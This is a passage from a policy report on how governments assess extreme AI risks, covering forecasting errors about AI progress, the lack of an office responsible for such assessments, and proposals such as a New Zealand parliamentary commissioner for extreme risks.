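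Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things the company heads said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although validating the result could take several years.

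Forecasters did better in other evaluations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact for FrontierMath at 40%. The clear exception, and the error that matters most to a security ministry, was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

A run of misses in one direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the misses may share a cause. Todd thinks that many of his came from not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so every forecast that assumed a partial return to the old pace was too slow. If progress slows in 2027, the same forecasters could all be wrong in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that individual forecasters have changed direction before. They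 moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. By November the trade publication Nextgov was quoting experts who thought that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

An official who had relied on the consensus at any point since 2023 would have had to revise their plan within about a year. This is a strong reason to repeat assessments often, but a weaker reason to believe the earliest predicted dates.

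### No office with the duty to assess

Boyd and Wilson point out that for many risks that span several departments, no person or organisation is responsible for the whole. Departments are busy with immediate problems, and while each thinks its own risks are important, none has the job of comparing risks across departments. A rogue AI system could involve the interior, health, energy, defence and digital ministries, so each can assume that another is dealing with it.

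This explanation fits the table better than the others. RAND wrote its assessment because an act of Congress required one. AISI's job is to test frontier AI, and its directors wrote to the prime minister about what they had found. The Norwegian Board of Technology has a standing mandate to look ahead and can choose its own subjects. In Canada, where nobody had to produce anything, the result was a one-day discussion and a report by think-tank authors.

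Germany's parliament has a capable technology assessment office, TAB, but it has not been asked to study the subject. TAB has completed more than 200 projects, and its reports become official papers of the Bundestag. Committees and parliamentary groups propose its topics, and their representatives choose among them by consensus, so a subject that one party finds alarmist may be hard to get approved.

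A general duty to report on risks is not enough to make governments assess extreme risks from AI. Britain assigns every risk on its register to a lead department, but the register still omits loss of control over AI. Since 2022, the chief executives of New Zealand's government departments have had to publish a long-term briefing every three years, independently of ministers, but they can do so without mentioning AI. Unless the duty names extreme risks, officials will fill the report with problems they already know.

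### Proposals for a standing body

Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand to create a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would work with a select committee of MPs. New Zealand already has a parliamentary commissioner for the environment. The new commissioner would report to Parliament, not ministers, and would cover AI alongside pandemics, nuclear winter and other catastrophes. Boyd and Wilson compared this with several alternatives, and the table lists the most practical ones.

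| Option | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary commissioner | A new law, guaranteed funding, a small expert staff | The government can ignore the advice |
| Auditor-General oversees risk assessment | A wider mandate and staff who can look ahead | One duty among many, in an office that mainly audits |
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | A longer outlook and a public register | Political pressure and a habit of secrecy |
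| Team under the chief science adviser | A few new posts | The work can stop when the adviser changes |
| Futures adviser in every ministry | One post per ministry, plus somebody to compare the results | Familiar problems crowd out strange ones |

None of these options would cost a government much. A commissioner with ten staff, at NZ$200,000 each including overheads, would cost about NZ$2 million a year, or 40 cents per New Zealander. A new team under the science adviser might cost a third of that, but it could easily be discontinued. New Zealand's chief science adviser once published a series of reports on risk, but the series ended after Peter Gluckman left the post and the government changed.

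The harder requirements are legal and political. Boyd and Wilson want the funding and reporting duties written into law, because a new government can defund or abolish a body that embarrasses it. They also want one named person to be responsible for the work. Requiring ministers to reply in public, as British ministers normally do to select committees, would partly address the main weakness.

The commissioner would rank risks by the avoidable harm expected from each one per year, which would put rare catastrophes and common emergencies on the same list. A 10% yearly chance of a flood that costs NZ$4 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs NZ$400 billion both come to an expected NZ$400 million a year. Probabilities like the 0.1% are difficult to estimate for AI risks, but whoever supplied the number would have to defend it in public.

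The ranking might disappoint people who worry about superintelligence, because it depends on how much of each risk is "avoidable". New Zealand's farms and remoteness mean it can do much more to survive a nuclear winter than to control an AI system in California. A commissioner could honestly rank AI below nuclear winter even after concluding that an AI catastrophe was more likely. In Britain or the United States, where the government has more influence over developers, the same method could put AI near the top.

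Larger countries could build on existing institutions. Britain could give AISI a legal duty to publish an assessment every year, with the Government Office for Science supplying the scenarios and the Cabinet Office auditing readiness. Most of the staff already work for the government, so this would mainly require parliamentary time. Germany's simplest option would be for a Bundestag committee to ask TAB for a study of loss of control, which would not require a law but would require the parties to agree on the question.
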